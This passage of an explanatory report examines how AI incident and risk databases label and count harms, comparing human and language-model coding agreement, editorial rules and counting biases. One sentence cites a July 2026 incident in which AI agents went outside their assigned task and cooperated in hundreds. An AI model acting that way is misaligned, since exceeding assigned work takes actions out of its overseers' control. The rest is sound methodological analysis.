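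Slattery and colleagues give AI-generated disinformation as an example of a risk that belongs in more than one domain. Take an invented entry: "People use AI to flood social media with false political stories, and voters stop trusting genuine news." At least three subdomains fit:

| Subdomain | Part of the entry that fits |
|---|---|
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Readers see false stories and may believe them |
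| 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Voters stop trusting genuine news |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | People use AI to manipulate public opinion |

MIT's coders have to choose the single most relevant category. For this entry that is probably 4.1, because the entry describes people acting on purpose, while MIT's definition of 3.1 covers systems that mislead "inadvertently". Someone who filters the database for misinformation (3.1) won't find the entry, although much of the harm it describes is misinformation.

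If the entry were only "AI-generated false political content", the choice between 3.1 and 4.1 would be close to arbitrary, because the two differ in intent and the entry wouldn't specify it. Unclear intent is common. Among the risks with causal labels, 35% are intentional, 35% are unintentional, and for the remaining 30% or so the source didn't make the intent clear. The causal taxonomy has an "other" option for such cases, so readers can see that something was unclear. The domain taxonomy has no such option, so readers can't tell an arbitrary choice from an obvious one.

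The MIT team has described this overlap in two incompatible ways. In March 2026, Slattery and colleagues wrote that many risks span several domains or subdomains. In an October 2026 study of 200 large companies, Saeri and colleagues, five of whom also co-wrote the March paper, described the subdomains as "designed to be mutually exclusive". This is true only in that each repository entry gets one label. The definitions still overlap, and the disagreements between coders fit the March description much better.

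### How often people agree with each other

The company study is the best evidence on human coders. In the second step of its 500-passage test of GPT-5.2, the model and the human coders chose which of the 24 risks each passage acknowledged, and they could choose several for the same passage.

| Decision | Measure | Two humans | GPT-5.2 and a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is any risk present? | Cohen's kappa | 0.43 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
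| Which risks? | Jaccard similarity | 0.48 to 0.64 | 0.51 to 0.76 |

Saeri and colleagues illustrate the task with a passage in which the chipmaker Intel warns that models may amplify society's biases, and that people can manipulate them into producing misinformation, phishing emails and other tricks. The published labels are 1.1 (discrimination) and 4.3 (fraud and scams). A second coder could reasonably add 4.1 for the misinformation, which would give a Jaccard similarity of 0.67. If the second coder used 4.1 instead of 4.3, the score would drop to 0.33, even though both coders understood the passage the same way.

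Two coders score 0.5, near the bottom of the human range, if each chooses three labels and two of them match. That much agreement is enough to tell roughly what a passage is about, but not enough to trust each label. The methods section also leaves out how the team scored passages in which neither coder found a risk. If these counted as perfect agreement, agreement on the remaining passages was lower than the averages.

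The company study's final results should be more reliable than these figures suggest, because a person reviewed all the evidence before deciding whether a company acknowledged a risk. But that reviewer could see GPT-5.2's labels and the quotations it selected, and the team gives no agreement figure for the final decisions.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a much smaller pilot, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Each reviewer had to choose one domain and one subdomain per incident. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final answers, which the team used to score eight language models.

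Most models did about as well on domains as the reviewers had when compared with each other. The models that did worse than the reviewers on subdomains fell short by about one incident. Every model scored well above the human baseline on the causal categories.

Ten incidents are too few to rank models. If a model got eight right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The comparison also favours the models slightly. Suppose the reviewers had agreed on six incidents, and the final answers had matched each reviewer on two of the other four. The human baseline would be 60%, but each reviewer would match the final answers 80% of the time. A model that scored 70% would beat the baseline but score lower than either reviewer.

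The Initiative treats the pilot as preparation for a larger study, which is needed because a language model assigns the MIT labels in the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes only informal spot-checks of the tool, and the one result it reports is for severity ratings. Mylius advised readers to treat patterns in the data as "illustrative" until further tests.

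### Tests against a human answer key

The other tests compare a model's labels with one set of human labels. They don't measure how much two people would have disagreed about the same items, so it is hard to tell which mismatches are the model's errors.

Rao and colleagues, who built the AI Model Risk Catalog, ran the only test on the repository's own entries. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o assign the entries to the seven domains and compared the results with the labels from MIT's coders. Accuracy was 83%, and the macro-averaged F1, which gives each domain equal weight, was 81%. If GPT-4o used each domain about as often as MIT's coders did, 83% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.8.

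Of the entries that GPT-4o labelled differently from MIT, it assigned 32 to malicious use, 26 to misinformation and 22 to AI system failures. Rao and colleagues reviewed these cases and concluded that many weren't errors. One entry covers the risk that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. MIT's coder labelled it discrimination and GPT-4o labelled it misinformation, and a third coder could have chosen privacy.

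Another entry is about anonymous actors who accumulate resources online, with Bitcoin's unidentified creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, as the example. GPT-4o labelled it malicious use, a natural reading of the words. MIT's coder put it under AI system failures, probably because the source argued that an AI system could do the same thing. A person who has read the whole document can label such an entry correctly, but users of the database may, like GPT-4o, have only the entry.

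GPT-4o did better on news articles. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) had it summarise each negative impact of AI reported in an article in one sentence. They then assigned 300 of these summaries by hand to one of the seven domains each, and GPT-4o did the same with an additional "other" option. The macro-averaged F1 was 0.90, with scores for individual domains ranging from 0.76 for human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance, to 1.00 for AI system failures.

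Part of the improvement over Rao's result probably comes from the summaries, each of which described a single impact in GPT-4o's wording. If a summary misrepresented its article, the people labelling the summary would all work from the same error, and the test would still count their agreement as a success. In a separate check, the authors found the summaries accurate for 48 of 50 articles, which suggests that such errors were uncommon.

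In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) report the highest scores. They collected 9,001 incidents and compared them with the risks that companies disclose in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 assigned each incident to one of the 24 subdomains and labelled other details, such as who was harmed and who provided the system. It had to support each label with a quotation from the incident reports.

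| Comparison | Sample | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and a person, all incident labels together | 100 incidents | 0.92 |
| Opus 5.5 and a person, all filing labels together | 100 passages | 0.89 |
| Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, risk category only | 10% of incidents | 0.88 to 0.90 |

The figure of 0.92 combines several kinds of label, so the person and the model could have agreed almost perfectly on which company made a system and less well on the risk category. Allmendinger and colleagues say that the person labelled the filing passages "blind", without seeing the model's answers, but they don't say this about the incidents. The two Claude models' agreement on the risk category is more relevant. With so many categories, a kappa near 0.9 means that they chose the same one for about 90% of incidents.

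### Why the scores differ

The tests set quite different tasks:

| Test | Text | Categories | Labels per item | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Passages of roughly 2,000 characters | 24 | Several | Jaccard similarity of 0.48 to 0.76 |
| MIT incident pilot | Reports on 10 incidents | 7 and 24 | One of each | Models close to the human baseline |
| Rao and colleagues | Short repository entries | 7 | One | 83% accuracy |
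| Allaham and colleagues | One-sentence summaries | 7, plus "other" | One | Macro F1 of 0.90 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Incident records and news articles | 24 | One | Kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 |

Coding only the seven domains is easier because a coder who confuses 4.1 with 4.3 still gets the domain right. It doesn't help with disinformation, where the choice is between domains 3 and 4, or with the medical-scribe incident, where the plausible labels are in domains 3, 5 and 7.

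High agreement is harder to reach when coders can assign several labels, because they must agree on how many risks a passage contains as well as which ones. Two coders who agree on the main risk but not on a secondary one get a perfect score in a single-label test and 0.5 in the company study. The company study's lower scores may reflect disagreements that could not appear in the single-label tests, so they are not evidence that its coders were worse.

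Length also affects agreement, but longer entries are not always easier or harder to code. A long passage can mention several risks in passing, which gives coders more to disagree about, but a full news report on one incident can help because it often reveals who did what and whether it was deliberate. A short entry can be easy to code if someone wrote it to describe a single impact, or nearly impossible if it has lost its context.

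The biggest difference is probably that Allmendinger and colleagues' instructions include six rules for close calls, while MIT's published definitions have none. One rule puts wrong information that misled someone in 3.1 and a wrong action, such as a car's or a robot's, in 7.3. Under that rule, the medical scribe's false claim about psychedelic mushrooms goes in 3.1 if it misled anyone. No rule covers the choice between 3.1 and overreliance (5.1), so a coder could still hesitate.

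For fabricated political content, the label depends on who made it. If a campaign, a state or a named political group produced or spread the content, it belongs in 4.1. A single fake by an unidentified maker belongs in 3.1. Two coders can apply this rule consistently, but a fake video of a candidate would move from misinformation to malicious use once a journalist traced it to a rival campaign, even though the video and its effects hadn't changed.

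The rule also departs from MIT's definition, because somebody presumably made the untraced video on purpose. The high kappa therefore applies to the MIT categories as Allmendinger and colleagues refined them. Another team that uses only MIT's definitions shouldn't expect the same agreement, and its counts for 3.1 and 4.1 might not be comparable with theirs.

Coders who helped build a taxonomy may also agree with one another more than outsiders do, because they often share unwritten habits for classifying borderline cases. None of these studies tested experienced and new coders on the same material, so the size of this effect is unknown.

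### When a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* found the same pattern as the company study did with GPT-5.2. It used its own expanded version of MIT's mitigation taxonomy, with 32 subcategories. Two people reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, while a language model reached 0.84 with one of them and 0.88 with the other.

Older models did worse. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which developed a taxonomy for AI security incidents, reported an average Jaccard similarity of 0.71 between three of its authors and about 0.55 between ChatGPT and people. The human comparison used only five incidents, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. The paper's advice to use models only to support human coders now looks dated for this kind of task.

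A model can agree with human coders more often than they agree with each other without understanding the categories better. Suppose coders choose independently and agree only when both pick the most common reading of a passage. Two people who each pick it 80% of the time will agree on 64% of passages, while a model that picks it 95% of the time will agree with each person on 76%. The model scores higher because it is more predictable, and it would do so even if the common reading were wrong.

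Predictable labeling is valuable in a database because similar entries get similar labels. However, when several people label a dataset, some of their mistakes cancel out, whereas a model that misapplies a category will repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

The MIT team and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a language model to map more than 950 laws and other AI governance documents to the MIT categories. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that they first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. In the full mapping, governance failure (subdomain 6.5) was one of the most covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that this result is unusable because the model misinterpreted the category. The model probably treated documents that set rules for AI as documents about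 the danger of inadequate rules.

A later page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative still lists governance failure among the five most covered subdomains. It may rank that high only because the documents were regulations, but readers who see only that page could easily conclude that lawmakers are very worried about weak regulation.

Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90, so the instructions produce consistent labels. This agreement is a weak check on whether the labels are right, because both models come from the same company and probably learned from similar data and methods. They may therefore misread a category in the same way. Independent evidence comes from the comparisons with a person, which cover only 100 incidents and 100 filing passages.

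### Which findings survive the disagreement

Large differences between clearly distinct categories are safe. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk much more often for system failures than for what they call social system harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power. They repeated the analysis with broader categories. The table shows the share of incidents for which the company disclosed no matching risk before or after the event:

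| Incidents and disclosures matched by | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|
| 24 subdomains | 33% | 98% |
| 7 domains | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 20% | 33% |

Social system harms do worse in every row, whichever categories are used. But the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 when domains replace subdomains, largely because a company's warning about inaccurate chatbots (3.1) then also counts as disclosing damage to the information ecosystem (3.2).

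The rule for political fakes also affects these results, since 3.1 counts as a system failure and 4.1 as a social system harm. Moving the untraced fakes from 3.1 to 4.1 would probably leave the gap in place, because at most 2% of companies disclosed 4.1 in any quarter and nearly every fake would count as undisclosed. But it would raise the overall share of undisclosed incidents, which is about half with the current labels.

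Small differences between closely ranked categories aren't reliable. In the US articles that Allaham and colleagues analysed, 20.2% covered discrimination and toxicity, 20.0% AI system failures and 19.5% misinformation. Relabelling a few dozen of the 7,893 articles could change that order.

Some of the study's political comparisons are also uncertain. Among US outlets rated as right-biased, 43% of articles covered malicious use and 36% covered discrimination and toxicity. But the study lists the complaint that AI models favour left-wing news outlets as an example of malicious use, and lists a very similar complaint, that ChatGPT's answers may be skewed against conservatives, under discrimination. The finding that right-biased outlets cover both subjects more than other outlets do is fairly safe, but which of the two they cover more could depend on how GPT-4o classified such complaints.

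Counts for rare categories are the least reliable. Suppose 30 of 1,000 entries concern multi-agent risks, and a coder misses 20% of them and wrongly adds 2% of the other entries. The category would contain 43 entries, 19 of which don't belong. With the same error rates, a category with 300 genuine entries would contain 254, and only 14 would be wrong. Overall accuracy can be high in both cases, so a single score for the whole taxonomy is little help to someone studying a rare risk.

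Giving each incident only one label can also make a rare category look even rarer than it is. A coder could label the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) because the agents went outside their assigned task, or as a multi-agent risk (7.6) because hundreds of them cooperated. If coders usually choose 7.1, the database will show almost no multi-agent incidents.

Two items can be in the same category and still describe different harms. Allmendinger and colleagues had two Claude models check 94 incidents whose category matched a risk the company had disclosed. Each model marked the disclosure as describing the actual harm in 89 cases. In one of the exceptions, Tesla's factory robots had performed poorly, but its filings warned only about failures in its vehicles. Both belong in category 7.3, lack of capability or robustness.

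Trends can be trustworthy even when the labels have a consistent bias. If a model always puts too many incidents in 4.1, a year-to-year increase in that category may still be real, provided the reports are otherwise similar. Switching models partway through would make the years no longer comparable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to relabel the whole AI Incident Database with its new model and instructions, which would avoid this problem. Some models also give less stable answers than others. Across all the labels in the pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.

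The Initiative has also suggested having the model score how relevant each domain is to an incident, instead of assigning the incident to a single domain. A disinformation campaign could then score highly for both misinformation and malicious use. Researchers could count it in either domain, or in both, and check whether their conclusion changes.

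## The AI Incident Database: news reports grouped and labelled by editors and models

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database. Before anyone categorises an incident, editors read news articles and other public documents to decide whether it belongs in the database, whether AI helped to cause it, and whether it has already been recorded.

The database has about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The numbers assigned to incidents on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1697 by 21 September 2026, but editors retire some of them when they merge duplicates. The number of reports is less certain. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a March 2026 count of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, although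 the numbers assigned to reports run to nearly 8,000.

A year before that count, Richards and colleagues found 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident. If the two counts are comparable, the database gained 404 incidents and 756 reports in a year, which is fewer than two reports per new incident, compared with almost five per older incident. Recent incidents have had less time to attract follow-up articles, but readers still have fewer reports to check those entries against.

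### From a submitted article to an entry

Anyone can submit an article through a web form, but Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted 49% of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, had submitted 149. Richards and colleagues confirm that the most active submitters are current or former editors, so the people who judge the articles often come from the same small group that submits them.

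Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) gives the current rules for what counts as an "alleged harm or near harm". An editor asks whether the article describes a specific event and identifies an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate.

Causation is the hardest of these to judge because the editor has to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Articles seldom contain enough technical detail to settle that.

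An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

Editors sort what they accept into three kinds of record:

| Record | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An alleged harm or near harm that has taken place | A fake AI-generated video of a candidate circulates and leads to an official complaint |
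| Issue | A danger that has not yet led to a qualifying event | Researchers show that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack |
| Variant | A separate incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harm as a known one | A translation system makes the same offensive error for another user |

At first the database only accepted incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain that within two years the editors had a backlog of submissions about real dangers that had not yet led to an incident. The editors added a category called "issues" for these submissions and plan to align it with what the OECD calls hazards.

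### One court filing, field by field

Atherton and McGregor's running example is an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained legal errors generated by AI. An editor who follows their guidance would fill in the main fields roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | The day the firm filed the motion, apparently 9 April 2026 |
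| Developer | No named company if the tool is undisclosed |
| Deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell LLP; law firms |
| Harmed parties | The bankruptcy court; parties to the case |
| Implicated systems | Generative AI systems; AI-assisted legal drafting systems |

Citations invented by a legal AI tool normally count as an incident once the document containing them is filed. If a colleague catches them in a private draft, the case is normally a product error or an issue instead. The database therefore covers only invented citations that somebody noticed after they had reached a court or a client, and can't be used to measure how often legal AI tools invent them.

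**Who counts as the deployer** is open to argument. The definition covers anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system. For a defective court filing, that could include the law firm, the lawyer who wrote the motion and the partner who approved the software. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to name a lawyer who signed such a filing if that person is central to the event. They warn against guessing the developer from evidence such as a law firm's list of clients.

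**When it began** could mean the day a lawyer used the tool, the day the firm filed the motion, or the day someone spotted the errors. Editors prefer the date of the harmful event, then the date when harm first occurred, and fall back on the date of a lawsuit or news article. Here they use the filing date because filing the motion was the harmful event.

The **number of incidents** is fairly clear here. One motion with ten false citations is one incident, and a later correction, apology or fine belongs to the same record. A defective motion in a different case would be a new incident. It would be a variant only if the same system had produced both motions, which an editor can't establish if neither filing names the tool.

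Editors also use judgement in wording the title. This incident's title ends "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors", without the usual "reportedly", which editors may leave out when an organisation has admitted the event or a court has made a finding. The founders originally left incidents untitled, according to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), because descriptions change as people learn more and because companies and non-profits would struggle to agree on the wording.

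### Harder cases

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes cases that fit the rules badly. One is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the decisions. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The editors could have created one incident for the whole scandal or one for each family.

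The editors gave the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led to the government's resignation, a single record, Incident 101. It therefore adds as much to the total as one defective court filing, but crashes involving the same model of car often have separate records. Both choices are reasonable for someone looking up a case, but they make the total a poor measure of how many people AI has harmed.

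Disinformation campaigns can lead to double counting. Editors may create one record for a campaign and another for a notable part of it, such as a deepfake of a particular politician, and may attach the same article to both. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to link the two records, so a researcher has to check the links to avoid counting the same harm twice.

Incidents can also be hard to classify when the possible harm is to society rather than to an individual. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but they included it because the combined effect could damage society. The 2026 guidance treats a study that reports only a statistical pattern as an issue rather than an incident, so an editor might well decide differently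 today. Atherton and McGregor apply their rules mainly to new and revised records, so incidents from different years may have met different criteria.

Allmendinger and colleagues had to write their own grouping rules when they pooled records from several databases. They told their language model to keep doubtful cases separate, because a wrong merge does more damage than a missed one. For unclear cases, the AI Incident Database's editors advise keeping the report and asking for a review. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would help these editors by suggesting which existing incident a new report belongs to.

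### Labels from CSET and other researchers

An editor's record shows who was involved and what happened. Other groups have added labels for the type of harm and its cause:

| Label set | Who or what assigns the labels | Incidents labelled | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | People | 100 | Harm, intent and responsible party |
| CSET, second edition | Two people per incident | 214 by 2024 | Whether harm was tangible or intangible, and who suffered it |
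| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | People with technical knowledge | 188 by 2024 | Likely technical cause |
| MIT categories | A language model | About 1,600 | Type of risk and its cause |

CSET's second edition counts harm as tangible only if there is an observable injury, loss or damage. For the bankruptcy motion, extra legal fees would probably qualify, while weaker trust in court filings would be intangible. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to know whether intangible harm occurred.

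The GMF labels separate what is known from what is only likely. For example, an annotator could label the goal of drafting a legal document as known and the use of a particular type of model as likely, supporting each label with a passage from the report and a reason. This works well for incomplete news articles but less well for deepfakes and other misuse, where the technology may have worked as intended.

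These careful labels cover only a small part of the database. In 2024, when the database had just over 750 incidents, CSET's second edition covered at most 29% of them and GMF at most 25%. Krawczyk and colleagues still found in 2026 that people fill in the optional labels inconsistently and that most records have only the basic fields. A researcher who filters by one of these labels may unknowingly be searching a small and unrepresentative subset.

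According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues then review the labels and check a random selection. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators without removing them, but they give no figure. The database publishes each annotator's labels separately, so an outsider could calculate one.

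The reports behind the first CSET edition often leave out even whether harm occurred. Annotators marked harm as having occurred in 41 incidents and as a near miss in 15. The AI Incident Database lists the answer as unclear or unknown for the other 44.

### A language model that rates severity

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to assign MIT's risk categories to the reports in the database and rate how severe the harm was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten come from CSET's work, and the team added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A company called Arcola AI built and runs the tracker's software.

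"Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. The bankruptcy motion would presumably get this rating for physical harm, and so would a car crash if the article didn't mention injuries. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether the incident caused no harm or the article didn't report any.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and cites a forthcoming article. But the tracker's main page still says that the team hasn't completed a systematic validation study. The published figures come from the Initiative's 10-incident pilot, in which the two reviewers also rated 10 types of harm. The pilot didn't cover the three types that the team added.

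The pilot used quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales that weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity, which is usually called "fair". Several models did at least as well against the reviewers' agreed answers, so the Initiative's claim is accurate for the pilot, but matching the experts was not a demanding standard.

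The reviewers may have agreed on most ratings despite a kappa this low, because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. That discount would be large if both reviewers often chose "negligible", as is likely when many harms don't apply to a given incident. A larger study should therefore report agreement separately for harms that at least one reviewer considered serious.

The tracker also sorts incidents by their risk level under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.56 on this, but four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The team then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to suggest clearer instructions. With all five of its suggestions, Opus 4.6 matched the human level, but the team tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents it used to develop them. The team plans to test future versions on incidents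 it has held back.

An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page put 3% of incidents at the "unacceptable" level, which covers uses the law prohibits. The page now gives 5%. The increase could reflect new incidents, a change in the model or its instructions, or ordinary labelling errors, and the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

Other researchers use the severity ratings as data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 44,940 ratings from 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings because the tracker rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately for 10 types of harm. All 30 come from the same few articles, so the dataset contains less independent information than its size suggests. If the model misunderstands what happened in an incident, many of that incident's ratings could be wrong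 together.

### What people agree on when they code incidents

A better test of human coding comes from Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which only 47 came from the AI Incident Database and 1,143 from the OECD's monitor. After a trial on a first batch, two team members coded the remaining incidents independently and then settled their differences. The team measured agreement before those discussions on a random sample of 150:

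| Label | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Category of harm | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 |
| How the system or its use failed | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 |
| Whether the harm is a plausible worst case | Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |

Krippendorff's convention is that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their results about types of failure as provisional.

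Some of those results are more reliable than might be expected from the 0.67. The coders had most trouble separating violations of contextual norms, such as a chatbot that discusses adult topics with children, from breaches of regulation. They also struggled to separate improper use from malicious use. The finding that norm violations were the most common failure, with 398 incidents to 227 for breaches of regulation, is therefore uncertain. But both types belong to a broader group of failures in how organisations deploy and oversee AI, and moving cases between them wouldn't change that group's total of 779 incidents, or 59%.

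Coders agreed least on the worst-case flag, which they used when reports didn't confirm whether harm had fully occurred. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* assumed the worst in these cases. In one of its 499 incidents, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the coders assumed that this was the wrong decision and had caused the owner significant harm. This approach helps map what could go wrong, but the resulting figures include unconfirmed harm.

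Agarwal and Nene reviewed the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and warned that submitters' and reviewers' biases could lead to inconsistent or wrong classifications. They inferred this from how the databases work and did not measure an error rate. The three doubtful entries they name are all from AIAAIC, including one about scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. They recommend regular quality audits, which is still sensible because Jiao's coders often disagreed even with a detailed codebook and practice.

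### Why the number of entries can rise

Booth (2026), writing in *Time*, reported that reports of AI-related incidents had risen 50% year over year. It is tempting to conclude that AI became 50% more harmful. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that such counts mix how often AI causes harm with how widely people use it and how readily anyone reports the harm. Editing adds a fourth factor:

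entries = uses × harms per use × share reported × share entered

Each row after the first changes one factor and gives the same 50% rise. The numbers are invented:

| What changed | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Share reported | Share entered | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1 | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| More use | 15 million | 1 | 20% | 50% | 150 |
| More dangerous systems | 10 million | 1.5 | 20% | 50% | 150 |
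| More press coverage | 10 million | 1 | 30% | 50% | 150 |
| More editing | 10 million | 1 | 20% | 75% | 150 |

Total harm rises in the second and third rows, but the systems become more dangerous only in the third. In the last two rows, total harm is unchanged but more visible.

Editing visibly affects the database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, or about 49 a month, up from about 34 a month in the year to March 2026. Some were not recent when editors added them. Of the five incidents on the home page on 21 September, one was the Kansas licence-plate case from 2022 and another dated from 2024. A third involved a police officer who had misused the same brand of licence-plate reader as in the Kansas case, so an editor may have been looking for similar cases.

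Sorting incidents by the date of the event removes part of this problem, but the count for the latest year will look too low at first, because editors will keep adding events from 2026 for years. Changes in the mix of incidents are also hard to interpret. In the earlier version of MIT's tracker, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. That could mean that fraud increased sharply, or that journalists and editors had become more interested in deepfakes.

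Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries represented two harmful conversations, and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025.

Of the 12 entries for 2025, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests, and three combined many cases. One of the combined entries drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. Neither the sixfold rise in entries nor the very large rise in estimated conversations measures how much more dangerous chatbots became. Most of the rise in estimated conversations probably comes from new sources that described many cases at once.

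Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately, then comparing how fast each has grown. If harm grows faster than use, the systems have probably become more dangerous or people are using them in riskier ways. Like consistent labelling errors, a constant reporting bias has little effect on this comparison, but the method fails when reporting habits change. The team recommends giving no answer when the evidence can't support even a rough estimate.

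The database's coverage of self-driving cars can be checked against California's records, because the state requires companies to report collisions. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues divided the history of these incidents into phases, like those of an epidemic, once with the AI Incident Database alone and once with the state's records. The two versions agreed with a kappa of 0.062, barely better than chance. Experts who read the same data found turning points that the statistics had missed, so the database may be more useful for reading about incidents than for counting them.

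## The OECD incidents monitor and the overlap between incident databases

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software for most of the work that human editors do at the AI Incident Database. The monitor entered its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, and now lists several times as many events as databases compiled by hand. Part of the difference comes from duplicate entries, so anyone counting incidents first has to work out which entries describe the same one.

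### How software turns news into entries

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the articles come from Event Registry, a platform that collects news from around the world and groups articles about the same happening into clusters. At this stage the clusters may or may not involve harm. Language models then sort them into three groups, as this invented story about a delivery robot illustrates:

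| News cluster | Classification |
|---|---|
| The robot knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks an arm | Incident, because harm occurred |
| Engineers find a fault that could stop the robot from braking | Hazard, because it could plausibly lead to an incident |
| The company launches the robot in a second city | Neither |

The OECD's descriptions of how much news the system covers don't match. The methodology page gives over 150,000 articles a day, while an OECD launch post gives 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day, so it is hard to tell how much of the world's press the models process. The system's detection method has also changed, since the OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate method for the period before November 2024. A jump or dip in incident counts around that date may come from the new method, unless the OECD has reprocessed the older articles.

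The OECD makes fairly modest claims about its results. On its website, it calls the system an "automated media discourse monitor", still in beta, and notes that incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A falling share doesn't mean AI is becoming safer. If articles about incidents double from 1,000 to 2,000 while all AI articles quadruple from 50,000 to 200,000, the share drops from 2% to 1%. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also limits its claims to media coverage, sorting the reports into 14 themes and describing whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining.

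### Why the OECD's count is six times larger

In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The two databases group news reports into incidents differently, so these counts do not show that the OECD has found six times as many harmful events.

The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up article that appears a week later can become a new event. Mengesha and colleagues think this probably raises the count noticeably, since journalists often return to an incident months or years later. At the AI Incident Database, an editor would normally attach the later article to the existing incident. The difference in definitions lowers the OECD's incident count relative to the AI Incident Database's, because the AI Incident Database counts near harms as incidents, while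 the OECD would usually class them as hazards.

Composite stories are another source of inflation. These are articles that combine many cases or describe a general pattern, such as a report on how chatbots respond to suicidal users. The OECD's filters often let them through as single events. Mengesha and colleagues discovered how common they are when they extended their search for harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm to the monitor's US entries:

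| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing composite stories and duplicates | 1 | 3 |

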